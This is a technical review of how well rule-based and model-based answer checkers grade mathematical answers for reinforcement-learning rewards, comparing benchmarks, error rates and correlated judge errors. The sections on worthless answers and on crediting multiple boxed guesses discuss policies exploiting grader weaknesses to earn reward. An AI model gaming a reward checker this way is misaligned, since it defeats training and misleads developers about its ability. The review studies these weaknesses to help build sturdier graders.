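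Labelling mistakes could account for some of that 12%. Suppose GPT-4o labels 66 of 100 Skywork answers correct and Math-Verify accepts 58 of them, for a recall of 0.88. If two of the eight rejected answers were really wrong, the true recall would be 58 out of 64, or 0.91. Mistakes on this scale could not explain the science results, where even the best checker missed 42% of the correct answers. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer matched the stored reference, so the test can't detect errors caused by wrong references.

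One of the false negatives came from a problem about the diagonals of a polygon with n sides. The reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the model wrote this as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A checker must be able to interpret the C notation to accept that answer. Such failures depend on each checker's rules, and the ranking of the checkers changes with the material. Math-Verify was slightly ahead of the Qwen-Math checker on Skywork-OR1 but 11 points behind it on science.

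Recall also fell as the responding model got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the two distilled models and was clearly higher on the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only strong models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. In a later paper, Xin attributes it to strong models writing correct answers in more varied ways. Dropping problems with awkward reference answers could help if the problems are responsible, but if the models' style is responsible, the checker would also reject correct answers to easy problems. Comparing the models only on problems that all of them solved would help to separate the two explanations. Under either one, a checker that looks adequate at the start of training may reject a larger share of correct answers later, as the policy begins to solve harder problems.

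Rule checkers do much worse on problems that people have picked as hard to grade. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 750 responses to 250 such problems, many chosen because their answers have complex formats. A conservative checker in Verl accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers. The Math-Verify library accepted 38.6% when called directly, and Verl's module built on that library accepted 68.4%. Precision was between 96% and 100% for all three. About half of the responses were correct, so the two checkers based on Math-Verify must have disagreed on at least about 15% of the responses, even though they share most of their code.

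### Answers rewritten without changing their value

Xin's audit rewrites a reference answer such as ½ without changing its value, for instance by adding a full stop or a line break, or by using a different LaTeX command for the fraction. The checker then compares the rewrite with the original. No person or model has to judge whether the two match, because the correct verdict follows from how the pair was made. Other rewrites change the value, for instance by adding one to a number, and accepting one of these is a false positive.

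The audit applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Two were Math-Verify, one set to read LaTeX and the other plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser derived from DeepSeek's mathematics models, and the fourth was the reference cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparisons. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites.

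Each configuration was scored only on the kinds of answer it is said to handle, so the totals differ, and Xin's description of this range as a spread on identical inputs isn't quite accurate. The paper also gives the rejection rates for the excluded kinds, so acceptance can be recalculated over all 31,266 equivalent pairs.

| Configuration | Accepted, claimed kinds only | Accepted, all 31,266 pairs |
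|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% of 28,570 | 87% |
| Reference cascade | 87.3% of 31,266 | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% of 31,266 | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% of 22,953 | 42% |

On equal terms, the string normaliser no longer leads, and the plain-expression setting looks even worse. Xin invented 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers because sets and intervals are rare in the source datasets. Excluding them also narrows the spread between checkers from 41 points to 31, with acceptance rates on the kinds of answer each checker claims to handle ranging from 57.5% to 88.3%.

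The string normaliser and the cascade both reach 87%, but they fail in different ways. The normaliser returned a verdict on every pair and erred by rejecting correct answers. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of pairs and was right on all the others. Just over half of the missing verdicts were on the unreduced fractions. Better equivalence rules would not help the cascade until it can parse its input. Counting missing verdicts separately also matters because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer of some kind would otherwise appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

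The audit's most quoted result is that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in its LaTeX setting. That share depends on the mix of test pairs, half of which were of that kind. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of the rewrites that changed only whitespace or punctuation and 37.5% of those involving sets, but the audit contained 15,704 pairs of the first kind and 634 of the second. With a different mix, another kind of change could have caused the most failures. It is still sensible to fix whitespace and punctuation first, since removing a final full stop takes one line of code.

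The audit does not measure how often a policy writes each form. For example, a full stop usually falls outside the box that holds the final answer, where it does not affect a checker that reads only the box. In Xin's later study of real responses, stray whitespace was the main category for only about 7% of the groups of rollouts. The acceptance rates above are therefore not estimates of recall in training. To estimate that, developers need to weight each form's acceptance rate by how often the form appears in their own rollouts.

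### The same library in two configurations

Math-Verify's LaTeX and plain-expression settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. Every pair should have been accepted, so each disagreement is a false negative by one of the settings. The two settings wrongly rejected about 20% and 58% of the pairs. Given the 49.9% disagreement, about 14% of the pairs must have been rejected by both, and comparing the settings' verdicts would not reveal those errors.

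Differences in settings may also explain contradictory reports about Math-Verify. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports an example from a manual audit in which Math-Verify rejected the answer 1/4 because the model had used the LaTeX command for a display-size fraction. In Xin's audit, the LaTeX setting accepted essentially all 4,146 fraction rewrites of this kind and the plain-expression setting rejected 93.8% of them, so a description of a reward is incomplete if it names Math-Verify without the setting.

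Where a checker looks for the answer can matter more than how it compares answers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) scored the same 4,000 responses by Qwen3-8B to MATH-500 problems in three ways. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but Qwen3 had earlier been trained to put answers in a box. A checker that read only the "Answer:" line measured an accuracy of 18.6%. Reading boxes as well raised the figure to 78.2%, and then switching from string matching to Math-Verify raised it to 96.4%. On the 2024 AIME, where every answer is an integer, switching to Math-Verify added only 2.5 points.

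The same post also reports scores for the model after training that taught it to write more concisely. Accuracy rose from 18.6% to 85.0% under the first checker but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% under Math-Verify. The trained model had begun to use the "Answer:" line without a box. The first checker could read this format, but Math-Verify could extract such answers only if they were numerical. A second pass over those lines recovered 3.2 points, nearly all of the apparent 3.4-point loss. The model's mathematical ability had barely changed, but a developer could have reported a large gain or a small decline, depending on the checker.

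Extraction errors have also distorted scores on public leaderboards. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes regrading 3,751 models. The older program had looked for each answer in one fixed closing sentence. After regrading, scores rose by 4.66 points on average, and scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old program couldn't read boxed answers.

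In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) list seven ways common checkers fail, which they found by reading a distilled DeepSeek model's solutions. Some checkers read the first boxed answer when a response has several, so a model that boxes 20 and then corrects itself to 25 gets no credit for the correction. Others reject 5, 3, 4 when the reference lists the same solutions as 3, 4, 5. They avoided most of these problems in their own benchmark by keeping only questions with integer answers and removing multiple-choice questions.

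### A tolerance that accepts wrong integers

Most of the failures so far are false negatives, but the reference cascade in Xin's audit also produced false positives. Its numerical tolerance grows with the reference, allowing an error of 0.05 on a reference of 500 and an error of 1 on a reference of 10,000. When the audit added one to integer references, the cascade rejected all 1,081 wrong answers with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected all of these wrong answers.

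The overall rate of 16.0% is the share of large references in the test, so the rate would be zero on a dataset of small integers and 100% on a dataset of large ones. The error is systematic and could matter in counting problems, where answers are often large and being off by one is a common mistake.

Working training code contains the same tolerance. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, adapted from the Qwen2.5-Math checker for a reinforcement learning framework, accepts numbers within one part in 10,000 of the reference. Requiring integers to match exactly would remove the off-by-one error without affecting rounded decimals. To allow for percentages, the code also accepts answers 100 times too large or too small, even when the problem doesn't involve a percentage, so 1,200 and 0.12 both pass against a reference of 12. A test on ordinary responses could easily miss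 these false positives, because few wrong answers are off by a factor of exactly 100.

### Rejections that may not be errors

Xin leaves some changes, such as boxing the answer, out of the error counts because whether a checker should accept them depends on what its designer intended. The string normaliser rejected every boxed answer in the audit, but it was not designed to extract answers from boxes, and a training program would normally do that before calling it. Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of the same boxed answers in its LaTeX setting and 8.0% in its other setting.

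Units are harder to handle. If the reference is 5 and the policy writes 5 cm, a strict checker may reject a correct answer. ModelScope's code deletes unit words before comparing, which fixes that case but also makes 5 cm, 5 m and 5 apples equivalent. The right rule depends on whether the question specified the unit, which a checker can't determine without access to the question.

The audit counts failures on unreduced fractions as defects in some checkers but not in others. The string normaliser and the plain-expression setting rejected all 2,062 of these fractions, but Xin does not count this as a defect because neither is claimed to handle them. The cascade is claimed to handle them, so its failures count. Xin acknowledges that these classifications are a judgement and publishes them so that others can disagree.

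Mayilvahanan and colleagues count it as a checker failure when a model boxes the correct answer, 42, later boxes 84, and receives no credit. A teacher who marks the final answer would also give no credit. Giving credit for any correct box suits a benchmark of what models can solve, but it would be a risky reward in training because a policy could learn to box several guesses.

### Whether errors cluster on the same problem

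GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem, so it matters whether a checker's mistakes are spread evenly or fall on whole groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight rollouts that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote for problems from three mathematics datasets. It found the intraclass correlation of 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56) that Gupta and Joshi cite.

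The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers containing text or units and 0.09 for those with stray whitespace, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin suggests that rollouts on one problem tend to share an answer form, so a checker that cannot handle the form fails on all of them.

Differences in difficulty between problems could produce the same pattern. If errors occurred on 90% of rollouts for half of the problems and on 10% for the other half, and rollouts on any one problem were independent, the intraclass correlation would be 0.64. This is higher than the observed figure, even though no error made another more likely. Xin acknowledges this and leaves separating the two causes to future work.

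A more basic problem is that the 0.53 correlation may not mainly measure the checker's errors. Human annotators labelled 5,556 of the study's 199,984 rollouts, but Xin computed the correlation without their labels, from the rules' verdicts against the reference answers. Those verdicts alone cannot distinguish correct answers that the checker rejected from wrong answers. The policy earned the reward on only about a quarter of its rollouts, so wrong answers probably made up most of the rejections. If those rejections count as checker errors, the correlation largely describes how the policy's own failures cluster on hard problems. The paper does not explain how it separated the two kinds of rejection. A cleaner test would label every rollout in a sample of groups and measure how rejections cluster among the correct answers only.

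The study's comparison of rule configurations doesn't depend on that correlation. Xin regraded the rollouts with four rule checkers, from exact string matching to one that parses fractions and ignores the order of sets, and recalculated each rollout's advantage. For any two checkers, at most 0.83% of groups contained a rollout whose advantage was positive under one and negative under the other. This is far below the 49.9% disagreement on rewritten answers, but that figure came from different checkers. The four checkers here also all read the same extracted answer, and a small model's correct answers are mostly short and plain. None of the four does symbolic algebra, so they could all wrongly reject 2√2 when the reference answer is √8, and the comparison would not count this as a disagreement.

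Counting reversed signs also misses groups that stop contributing to training because all their rollouts receive the same reward. This happened in 67.0% of the eight-rollout groups under exact matching, compared with 64.8% under the most flexible checker. Exact matching therefore removed the learning signal from about one more group in every fifty, usually without reversing any advantage. Xin trained no policy in either study, so neither shows whether a loss of that size would noticeably slow learning.

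## Tests of generative graders against known answers

Model graders are needed most for answers that rules can't match, so Huang and colleagues first tested them on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, all from the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. The table gives averages over the four mathematics datasets, again with GPT-4o's labels taken as the truth.

| Grader | Trained for grading | Precision | Recall |
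|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Random guessing gave a precision of 0.17, so about one in six of these answers was correct. All the models did far better, but those without special training missed between 41% and 51% of the correct answers.

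The researchers also trained their own grader, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. They had the small distilled DeepSeek model judge answers to 1,000 problems several times over, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 judgements that matched GPT-4o's. Recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Some of that gain may not come from better judgement, because only the trained graders saw the problem in their prompt, and because GPT-4o also labelled the test.

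### Why the same graders look better on all answers

The graders score much higher when they mark every response, including the ones Math-Verify accepted. Each cell below gives precision and then recall, first for the grader alone and then for a hybrid of the grader and Math-Verify.

| Grader | MATH, alone | MATH, hybrid | Skywork-OR1, alone | Skywork-OR1, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 0.999 / 0.951 | – | 0.988 / 0.877 | – |
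| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.991 / 0.780 | 0.992 / 0.976 | 0.948 / 0.721 | 0.954 / 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.997 / 0.954 | 0.998 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.880 | 0.971 / 0.904 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.997 / 0.988 | 0.997 / 0.996 | 0.989 / 0.925 | 0.989 / 0.958 |
| general-verifier | 0.997 / 0.983 | 0.997 / 0.996 | 0.980 / 0.958 | 0.980 / 0.976 |

Recall is higher than in the first test because that test had removed the easily matched answers, which make up most of the correct ones. Precision is higher mainly because a far larger share of the answers is correct. Skywork-OR1 shows both effects. The published rates imply that about 640 of every 1,000 responses there were correct. Math-Verify accepts roughly 561 of these and 7 wrong ones, which leaves 79 correct and 353 wrong answers for Qwen2.5-1.5B to grade. The model accepts about 36 of the 79 and 27 of the 353, so its precision on these remaining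 answers is 36/63, or 0.57. The hybrid accepts 597 correct answers and 34 wrong ones in total, for a precision of about 0.95.

Despite the reassuring second figure, the number of wrong answers that earn a reward has risen from 7 to 34, and the false-positive rate from about 2% to 9%, while the number of rejected correct answers has fallen from 79 to 43. Using general-verifier instead would produce only about 15 errors of each kind. The two hybrids have similar precision on all answers (0.95 and 0.98), so the test on rejected answers is a better guide to which model to put behind a rule checker.

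A small reasoning model can also be worse than rules when used alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model rejected 22% of the correct answers on MATH, while Math-Verify rejected 5%. The model's scores on the two sets imply that it rejected about a fifth of the correct answers that the rules had matched. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overthinking on simple cases. A hybrid avoids the problem because it doesn't pass those answers to the model.

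### Two benchmarks named VerifyBench

Two unrelated groups have each published a benchmark for graders called *VerifyBench*, and both use human labels. For one of them, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected problems with reference answers from 41 sources and had 22 models answer them. At least two people labelled each response, and a third settled any disagreement. The finished set has 1,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong response. The problems are divided equally among those with numerical, expression, multiple-choice and text answers. Just over half of the 2,000 responses are to mathematics problems, and the rest are to logic and general reasoning problems.

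The same paper introduces VerifyBench-Hard, which is drawn from 1.45 million generated responses. Five language models graded the responses, and only those on which the models split three to two were kept. After human labelling, 1,000 responses remained, of which 709 are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |
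| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |

The paper's text gives 72.4% as the best score on the hard set, but its own results table lists 87.9% for two graders.

Some models scored low partly because of how the set was built. If five models split three to two on a response, either three of them are right or two are, so their average accuracy on such responses must lie between 40% and 60%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B were among the five. The average for all five is 60.6%, slightly above the limit, presumably because some verdicts changed when the models graded the responses again. Their drop from the standard set to the hard one was therefore guaranteed, and it is weak evidence of how they compare with models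 that were not used in the selection.

GPT-4o was not one of the five, yet it did hardly better than a grader that rejects every answer. This matters because Huang and colleagues treat GPT-4o's labels as the truth in their tests. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o on about 97% of ordinary answers, but its remaining errors are probably concentrated in unusual answers. The answers that Math-Verify rejects include many unusual ones, so the precision and recall figures for those answers are less certain than the figures for all answers.

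Rule checkers did better on numbers than on any other type of answer. Math-Verify scored 85.6% on the numerical answers in the standard set but only 51.6% on text, which is close to chance. On the hard numerical answers it scored 84.5%, the highest of any grader tested. However, the hard set consists of answers that language models disagreed on, and a checker that rarely accepts anything does well where most answers are wrong, so this score doesn't make Math-Verify the best grader for numbers.

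The language models also made some of the mistakes that rule checkers make. They often rejected correct lists of values because the order differed from the reference, and correct expressions because they were unsimplified. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on numerical answers overall, but 87.1% on those with several values and 78.1% on equations. Most of the models depended heavily on the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it from the prompt, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% with or without it.

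### Specialised and general graders

The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers university-level and competition problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A single reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered nearly 4,000 of them, and experts labelled its responses, which averaged 4,553 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The graders received either the extracted answer or the whole response, and could write up to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens.

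The 8-token limit ruled out graders that reason before giving a verdict, because it cut them off before they reached one. It made almost no difference to xVerify-8B, which gives its verdict immediately. When xVerify-8B graded whole responses, its overall accuracy was 90.0% under the short limit and 90.1% under the long one.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised graders are more accurate and that general models are more likely to accept unusual but correct answers. Their results for whole responses and long outputs only partly support this.

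| Grader | Kind | Overall accuracy | Overall recall | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | Specialised | 90.1% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 55.8% |
| general-verifier | Specialised | 79.0% | 93.0% | 68.8% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Specialised | 81.9% | 86.4% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | General | 91.1% | 93.7% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 84.7% | 90.3% | 74.7% | 70.7% |

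Qwen3-14B, a general model, was the most accurate grader in this setting, ahead of a model from the same family more than twice its size. The specialised graders differ more from each other than from the general ones. If about half of the responses are correct, the overall figures imply that xVerify-8B accepted about 5% of wrong answers, Qwen3-14B about 11% and general-verifier about 35%. Gupta and Joshi find that model graders tend to err by accepting wrong answers. General-verifier shows that tendency here, but xVerify-8B shows the opposite one in mathematics, where it rejected 44% of the correct answers.

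The results for general-verifier also conflict with the earlier test, in which it had the best recall and a precision of at least 0.98 on all answers. Here it was wrong on 31% of the mathematics responses. Since it missed only 12% of the correct ones, most of those errors must be false positives. Unlike the earlier test, this one used harder problems and had the grader read whole responses instead of extracted answers. Li and colleagues also gave every grader the prompt written for xVerify, which may well handicap its rivals. A developer should test a grader with the prompt and input format that the training program will use, because neither benchmark's ranking is likely to hold for a different setup. The recall figures also need care because the paper's two results tables swap the recall of two other xVerify models.

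### Newer graders

Accuracy on these benchmarks has continued to rise. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) report in *AutoVerifier* that GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 96.3% on Yan and colleagues' standard set and 90.3% on their hard set with the official prompt. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, a grader that can run calculations and convert units, scored 96.6% and 91.9% with only 4 billion parameters. Exact string matching scored 50.6% and 70.8%, almost exactly what a grader would get by rejecting every answer.

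AutoVerifier itself scored 96.8% and 92.4%. It starts from GPT-5.4-Mini and 5,000 labelled examples, looks for recurring mistakes, and writes each correction as code or as an addition to the prompt. New code is used only if it causes no new errors on the examples. During grading, the code gives the verdict where it applies, and the model grades everything else. Averaged over four benchmarks, the improved prompt scored only 0.3 points higher than the official one, and adding the code raised the score by another 1.8 points.

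Some of what AutoVerifier learns is grading convention rather than mathematics. Zhao and colleagues note that 1 + 3.14 is wrong for an exact problem whose answer is 1 + π, but may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects rounding. A grader that learns which answers the labellers accepted will score higher on similar labels, but it may not be a better grader for training if the training designer wants different conventions.

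### Answers with no content

These accuracy figures don't measure how a grader handles answers that make no attempt at the problem, because ordinary test sets contain few such answers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks can't identify reward hacking. A rule checker normally rejects an empty or meaningless answer because it finds nothing equal to the reference, but model graders sometimes accept one.

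Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer and counted how often each grader accepted them. Every generative grader accepted some, at widely varying rates. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted 77.9% of one kind. The two xVerify graders, which are discriminative, accepted at most 1.1% of any kind in the paper's main results.

A grader's accuracy on real answers poorly predicted how often it accepted worthless ones. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, general-verifier had the highest recall, yet it accepted up to 28.5% of worthless answers. The smallest xVerify model had a mediocre recall of 0.62 and accepted no more than 0.4% of them. Fine-tuning R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B raised its recall but also its acceptance of one kind of worthless answer, from 21.7% to 35.0%. Policies have learned to exploit graders like this one in training.

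Larger models usually accepted fewer worthless answers, but there were exceptions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of one kind of worthless answer, while the 14B and 72B versions accepted none. The rates also depend on the test. Gupta and Joshi report that in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which used different answers, Qwen2.5-72B had an average false-positive rate of 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. A low rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that a grader will be safe with a different prompt or a different kind of worthless answer.

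Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the discriminative graders did so well. One is that the answer being graded can influence the text a generative grader writes before its verdict, whereas a discriminative grader produces no intermediate reasoning. The other is that training a model only to separate correct answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore superficial features, while a model that has learned to produce free text is more likely to respond to style.

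Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate either. The only discriminative graders tested were two xVerify models, which also had different training data from the generative graders, so their resistance could come from that data. Some generative models also resisted most of the worthless answers, so writing out reasoning does not by itself make a grader easy to fool. Researchers could test the first explanation by training two copies of one model on the same labelled answers, one to reason before its verdict and the other to give the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they ran reinforcement learning with xVerify-3B, which supports using that grader but doesn't show why it is robust.

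### Errors that several models share

A developer who distrusts one model grader may ask another model to check it, which works well if the two make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families differed. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct.

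Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair. If the average correlation is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

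Some of this reflects ambiguous sentences, since the judges are marked wrong whenever they agree with a minority of the human annotators. By Kohli's estimate, even ten people gave the equivalent of only 4 to 6 independent votes. But ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the correlation was 0.44 on a second task, where the judges picked the better of two responses and the right choice was fixed in advance.

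Choosing judges from different companies helped little in Kohli's main test. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, but its 21 judges were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation in Kohli's test from 0.39 to 0.46, which is a reason to doubt that two generative graders will correct each other simply because both write out their reasoning.

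Newer models are more accurate, but their mistakes overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For five older open models with an average accuracy of 66%, the correlation was 0.20.

If two judges have the same error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\phi$, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is $e + \phi(1-e)$. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that is about 60%, so one of these models would catch only about 40% of another's mistakes. An independent judge of the same accuracy would catch 92%.

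Weaker models are of limited help in checking leading ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and the older open ones. At their average accuracies, an open model would catch a little over half of a leading model's mistakes, but it would also dispute about a third of its correct verdicts, and someone would have to settle every dispute. Adding the five open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of the three newest models alone reached 93.3%.

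These studies cover sentence pairs, preferences and shopping labels, not the comparison of a mathematical answer with a reference. Graders may share fewer misjudgements on that narrower task, but a comparable measurement for mathematics graders would need human labels on answers that the graders agree about. VerifyBench-Hard can't provide this measurement because it includes only answers on which its five screening models disagreed, which excludes any answer that all five misjudged.

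## Who is right when the two graders disagree

The tests described so far scored each grader separately against known answers. A few studies have instead run a rule checker and a language model on the same answers, then had people or stronger models decide which was right when the two disagreed. In a study from Meta, the language model was right in 94% of disagreements, while in an experiment on MATH-500 the rule checker was right in more than 80%. Most of this difference comes from which models did the grading, what the answers looked like and how the researchers picked the disagreements.

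### Disagreements about matrices, sets and functions

Meta's *Reasoning over mathematical objects* provides the most direct comparison, using a test set called Principia VerifyBench. Two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, answered advanced problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Math-Verify and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, then compared each answer with its reference. The researchers drew 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted.

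Eight annotators judged 50 answers each, with the option of choosing "I don't know", and every answer received two labels. The researchers kept the 168 answers on which both annotators gave the same definite verdict. o3 was right on 158 of them, or 94.05%. Exactly one grader is right in each disagreement, so Math-Verify was right on the other 10, or 5.95%.

The published precision and recall imply how the 168 answers split.

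| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only o3 accepted | 70 | 5 |
| Only Math-Verify accepted | 5 | 88 |

The first row contains familiar failures of rule checkers. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is −4n**i**, with the imaginary unit in upright type, and the policy wrote −4in. In another, the reference is an infinite product indexed by n, preceded by the words "The generating function is", and the policy wrote the same product indexed by m. A rule checker needs explicit rules to treat the answers in each pair as equivalent.

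The second row is more surprising, since rule checkers had a precision of about 0.99 in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The row includes only the 93 answers that Math-Verify accepted and o3 disputed. In these disputes o3 was nearly always right, but that doesn't mean Math-Verify often accepts wrong answers.

o3 did about equally well in both directions (93% and 95%), so the half-and-half sampling hardly affects its overall score. The 32 excluded answers could matter more. Of these, 25 were answers that only o3 had accepted, so the annotators evidently found o3's acceptances harder to confirm than its rejections. If o3 had been wrong on all 32, it would have scored 158 out of 200, or 79%, still far better than the rules.

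The researchers also ran other model graders on the 168 answers. The paper's text mentions 13, but its results table lists nine. The error counts below follow from the graders' precision and recall.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Wrong answers accepted (of 93) | Correct answers rejected (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 5.95% | 88 | 70 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 81.55% | 5 | 26 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 82.74% | 14 | 5 |
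| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.69% | 4 | 15 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.66% | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.26% | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.45% | 6 | 4 |
| o3 | 94.05% | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.64% | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 2 | 6 |

The figures for general-verifier are consistent only if it also gave no usable verdict on ten answers, and those for Qwen3-14B only if it gave no usable verdict on one. The paper attributes the weaker scores of the specially trained graders mainly to low recall. That is true of the three CompassVerifier models, but general-verifier erred mostly by accepting wrong answers.

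The ranking of the top graders means little, because GPT-OSS-120B was right on only two more answers than o3, and both GPT-OSS models were grading answers that one of them had written, which may have helped them. The result for Qwen3-4B is more useful, because it shows that a grader does not have to be very large to outperform Math-Verify on these disagreements. This small general model was right on 155 of the 168.

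### From disagreements to overall accuracy

Meta's researchers cite the 94% to justify using o3 as the judge for their benchmark. The figure is good evidence that o3 is the more accurate of the two graders on such answers. Errors that both graders make count equally against each, so the one that is right in more of the disagreements is more accurate overall. But the figure doesn't show how accurate either grader is, or how much their accuracy differs.

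Suppose the two graders mark 1,000 answers and o3 is right in 94% of the disagreements. If they disagree on 20 answers, the rules are wrong on about 19 of those and o3 on about 1. If they disagree on 300, the rules are wrong on 282 and o3 on 18. Both graders may also be wrong on some answers they agree on.

| Disagreements | Shared errors | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 98.1% | 99.9% |
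| 20 | 100 | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 71.8% | 98.2% |
| 300 | 100 | 61.8% | 88.2% |

A developer could reasonably keep the rules in the first row and save the cost of running a model, but the rules would be a poor choice in the third. Math-Verify would score 6% on the disagreement set in all four cases.

### Rejections that two models overturn

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger set of answers, but only ones that the rules had rejected. They had a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters write four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, which has more than 250,000 problems with reference answers. A rule checker, Prime Verifier, marked the responses, and the researchers kept the 226,000 that contained a boxed answer but failed the check.

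Two language models re-judged all of these rejected answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its verdict directly, while xAI's Grok-3-mini reasoned first. Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as a mistake only if both models accepted the answer, which happened in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. They checked 200 of those cases by hand and agreed with the models on all but one, where the answer was missing a component.

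The hand check shows that the overturned rejections were almost all real false negatives. It doesn't cover the 139,000 rejections that at least one model upheld, and some of those were probably false negatives too. The 38.5% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, assuming the reference answers are correct. The two models also found three problems whose reference answers were wrong.

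Xu and colleagues sorted the reasons the rules had failed into seven broad classes with 31 subclasses, and had Grok-3-mini assign them to the affected problems. The most common cause was that either the reference or the response contained words as well as mathematics. The second was formatting, such as a missing space or a different delimiter, and the third was notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. Since a model assigned the causes, their order is probably more reliable than their exact shares. More than half of the rejected answers to problems from CN_K12, a source of Chinese school mathematics, were correct.

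### Why 38.5% is not a false-negative rate

The abstract of *TinyV* reports false negatives in over 38% of the model's responses, but the figure is a share of the responses the rules rejected, not of the correct responses.

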